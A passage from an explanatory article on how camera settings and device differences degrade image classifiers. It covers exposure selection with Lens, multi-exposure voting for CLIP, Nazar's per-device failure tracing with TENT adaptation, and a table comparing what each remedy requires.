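| ResNet-18, prints | 34.6% | 25.1% |
| EfficientNet-B0, prints | 39.6% | 31.4% |

The fast version left out the slow exposures that the dimmer prints needed, but it still beat auto exposure on those prints by 12.0 points for ResNet-18 and 11.5 for EfficientNet-B0.

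A phone with a fixed aperture would have only nine combinations of the tested ISO values and shutter speeds, with exposure times totaling about 0.8 seconds. The app would also have to turn off auto exposure.

### Moving scenes and confident mistakes

Lens assumes that the scene stays the same while the camera takes its photographs. Someone walking at 1.4 metres per second covers more than 3 metres in 2.41 seconds and about 22 centimetres in 0.16 seconds. The photograph on which the model is most confident may then show an object's earlier position.

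Recent camera-control methods choose settings without taking a full set of photographs each time. In *JOCA* (2025), a network uses the current frame to predict the exposure time and gain for the next one. *ADEPT* (2026), a method for estimating distances from a single camera, scores each capture and uses recent scores to choose the next settings as the camera moves and the light changes. These methods are better suited to video, but the first frames after a sudden change may still be poor.

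A moving camera also needs an exposure short enough to limit blur but long enough to avoid a dark image. *Artificial Tripartite Intelligence* (2026) describes a controller that shortens the exposure when there is movement, but never below a minimum that depends on the light. The controller raises the ISO to compensate, up to a limit that controls noise. The minimum exposure allows some blur because vision models often perform better on moderately blurred images than on images with almost no signal.

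Lens can return a confident mistake even when nothing moves. If the model gives "water bottle" 60% in a well-exposed photograph and "bubble" 90% in an overexposed one, Lens returns "bubble". On the screen, at least one setting gave the right answer for 95.4% of the scenes on average, but Lens was right on only 85.6%, so it missed about 10% of the scenes it could have got right. On the prints, it missed about 23% of such scenes.

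### Voting across several exposures

In December 2025, Im and colleagues proposed a way to avoid some of these mistakes in CLIP. Their method chooses photographs that look familiar to the model and then takes a vote:

1. The camera takes up to 27 photographs of the scene at different settings.
2. Software makes 63 cropped or flipped copies of each photograph, giving 64 versions.
3. The method compares the model's early-layer values for each photograph with typical values for ImageNet pictures.
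4. It keeps the five closest photographs, and then the 3% of their 320 versions with the lowest entropy.
5. Each remaining version votes for a label.

The closeness score for photograph i is:

S_i = −(1/L) Σ_l (‖μ_i,l − μ_s,l‖² + ‖σ²_i,l − σ²_s,l‖²)

Here μ and σ² are the means and variances of the values in layer l, s stands for the ImageNet pictures, and L is the number of layers compared. A score closer to zero means a closer match.

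Accuracy was 87.85% on the screen and 67.28% on the prints. With Lens, the same version of CLIP scored 84.40% and 64.68%. With auto exposure, the best method that adapts the model or its input text reached 58.17% and 41.70%.

Much of the benefit comes from choosing a good exposure. With only the closest photograph, the method still reached 86.90% on the screen and 66.72% on the prints, so voting across five exposures added less than one percentage point. Choosing five exposures at random gave 86.52% on the screen but only 61.90% on the prints, where many exposures were too dark.

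Im and colleagues also found that when Lens chose the wrong answer, the model's internal values were often far from those for ordinary pictures, which suggests that Lens makes mistakes on unfamiliar photographs. But the new score needs careful tuning, because accuracy on the prints was 67.28% when it used the first three layers and 18.22% when it used all twelve.

The full version processes 27 × 64 = 1,728 pictures for each scene, far too many for a quick answer on most phones. Smaller sets of exposures reduce the work, but the researchers recommend the method mainly for static scenes where accuracy matters, such as inspection and security monitoring. Neither this study nor the one on Lens tested whether the model's answers agreed more often between two different cameras.

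### Tracing a problem to a group of phones

Developers usually can't tell when an app starts failing on one phone model, because users don't label their photos. *Nazar* (Hao, Karayanni and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that looks for such problems by comparing many devices.

Each phone flags a photograph if the model's confidence is below 90%. The phone sends the result to a server, along with details such as the device, location, time and model version. The server searches for details that often occur with flags.

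Suppose the log covers 10,000 photographs. Phone A took 1,000 of them and flagged 600, while the other phones took 9,000 and flagged 1,800. The server calculates:

- The share of phone A's photographs with a flag: 600 / 1,000 = 60%
- Phone A's share of all flags: 600 / 2,400 = 25%
- The risk ratio, which compares phone A's flag rate with that of the others: 60% / 20% = 3

By default, Nazar requires at least 51% for the first figure, 1% for the second and 1.1 for the third. Phone A meets all three minimums, so it counts as a possible cause. The server also checks combinations of up to three details. If "phone A" and "phone A in New York" both count as possible causes, the server merges the narrower one into the broader one.

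The server then tests whether the remaining explanations overlap. For example, New York may have a high flag rate only because many people there use phone A. The server temporarily removes phone A's flags and recalculates the figures for New York. If New York no longer stands out, the server drops New York as an explanation.

The default limits could miss ordinary camera differences. If phone A flagged 300 of its 1,000 photographs, its rate would still be 1.5 times that of the other phones, but the difference would be missed because 30% is below the 51% minimum. A developer looking for smaller differences would have to lower that minimum and accept more false alarms.

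A high flag rate also doesn't prove that the camera is at fault. Hao and colleagues found that flags became more common when users photographed more of the animals that were difficult for the model. The log may not contain the real cause. For example, if one manufacturer's lenses are faulty but the log doesn't record who made each lens, the system may identify several phone models as separate causes. And if a phone's images lead the model to make mistakes with high confidence, that phone may produce few flags.

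### Fixing one cause at a time

After finding a likely cause, Nazar uses TENT to adapt a version of the model for the affected devices. Phones upload 1% of their pictures by default for this. The server changes only the normalisation layers, so an update for ResNet-50 takes 0.4 MB instead of 92 MB.

To test this approach, Hao and colleagues divided animal photographs into 17 groups. They added a different kind of damage, such as blur, noise or fog, to each of 16 groups and left one unchanged. ResNet-50's average accuracy was 38.7% without adaptation, 42.4% with one version adapted to all the groups together, and 61.5% with a separate version for each group.

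TENT did much better here than in *SysNoise*, probably because fog and heavy noise change a picture far more than a different decoder does. The system was also given the type of damage in each picture. Getting the type wrong would lower the score a lot, because the version adapted to fog scored 66.7% on foggy pictures but only 26.8% on undamaged ones.

On street photographs with simulated rain, snow and fog, the complete system's average accuracy was 10.1% to 19.4% higher than with one version adapted to everything. But it wasn't tested on real differences between phones. The *SysNoise* results suggest that TENT could make the model less accurate on a phone whose colour or decoding differs slightly. A developer could still use the system's monitoring to find that phone, then take ten photographs per class with it and apply stability training.

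### What each remedy requires

The remedies differ in what a developer has to collect and control.

| Remedy | New photographs | Labels | Retraining | Camera access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability training with another phone | Matching pairs, or about ten per class | Yes | Yes | Ordinary photographs are enough |
| Stability training with random distortions | None | Existing labels | Yes | None |
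| Top three labels | None | None | No | None |
| HeteroSwitch | Users' own photographs, which stay on their phones | Yes | Yes, on the phones | None |
| Training with real exposures | Many settings for each picture | Existing labels, if the pictures already have them | Yes | Manual settings during collection |
| Mixed decoders and resizing | None | Existing labels | Yes | None |
| Lens | Several for every scene | None | No | Manual settings whenever the app runs |
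| Voting across exposures | Several for every scene, plus a reference collection | None | No | Manual settings whenever the app runs |
| Nazar | A sample of users' photographs | None | Small updates without labels | None |

Random distortions and mixed decoders are the easiest changes for a developer who already plans to retrain, because they use pictures the developer already has. Developers who can't change the model have fewer choices. They can show several labels, control the exposure, convert raw files with the same software on every phone, or use JPEG settings designed for the model.

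Camera control can prevent a loss of detail that training can't repair, but it can't improve photographs already taken or correct for a different decoder or resizing method. An app that accepts both live pictures and saved photographs would therefore still need a model that tolerates differences in processing.
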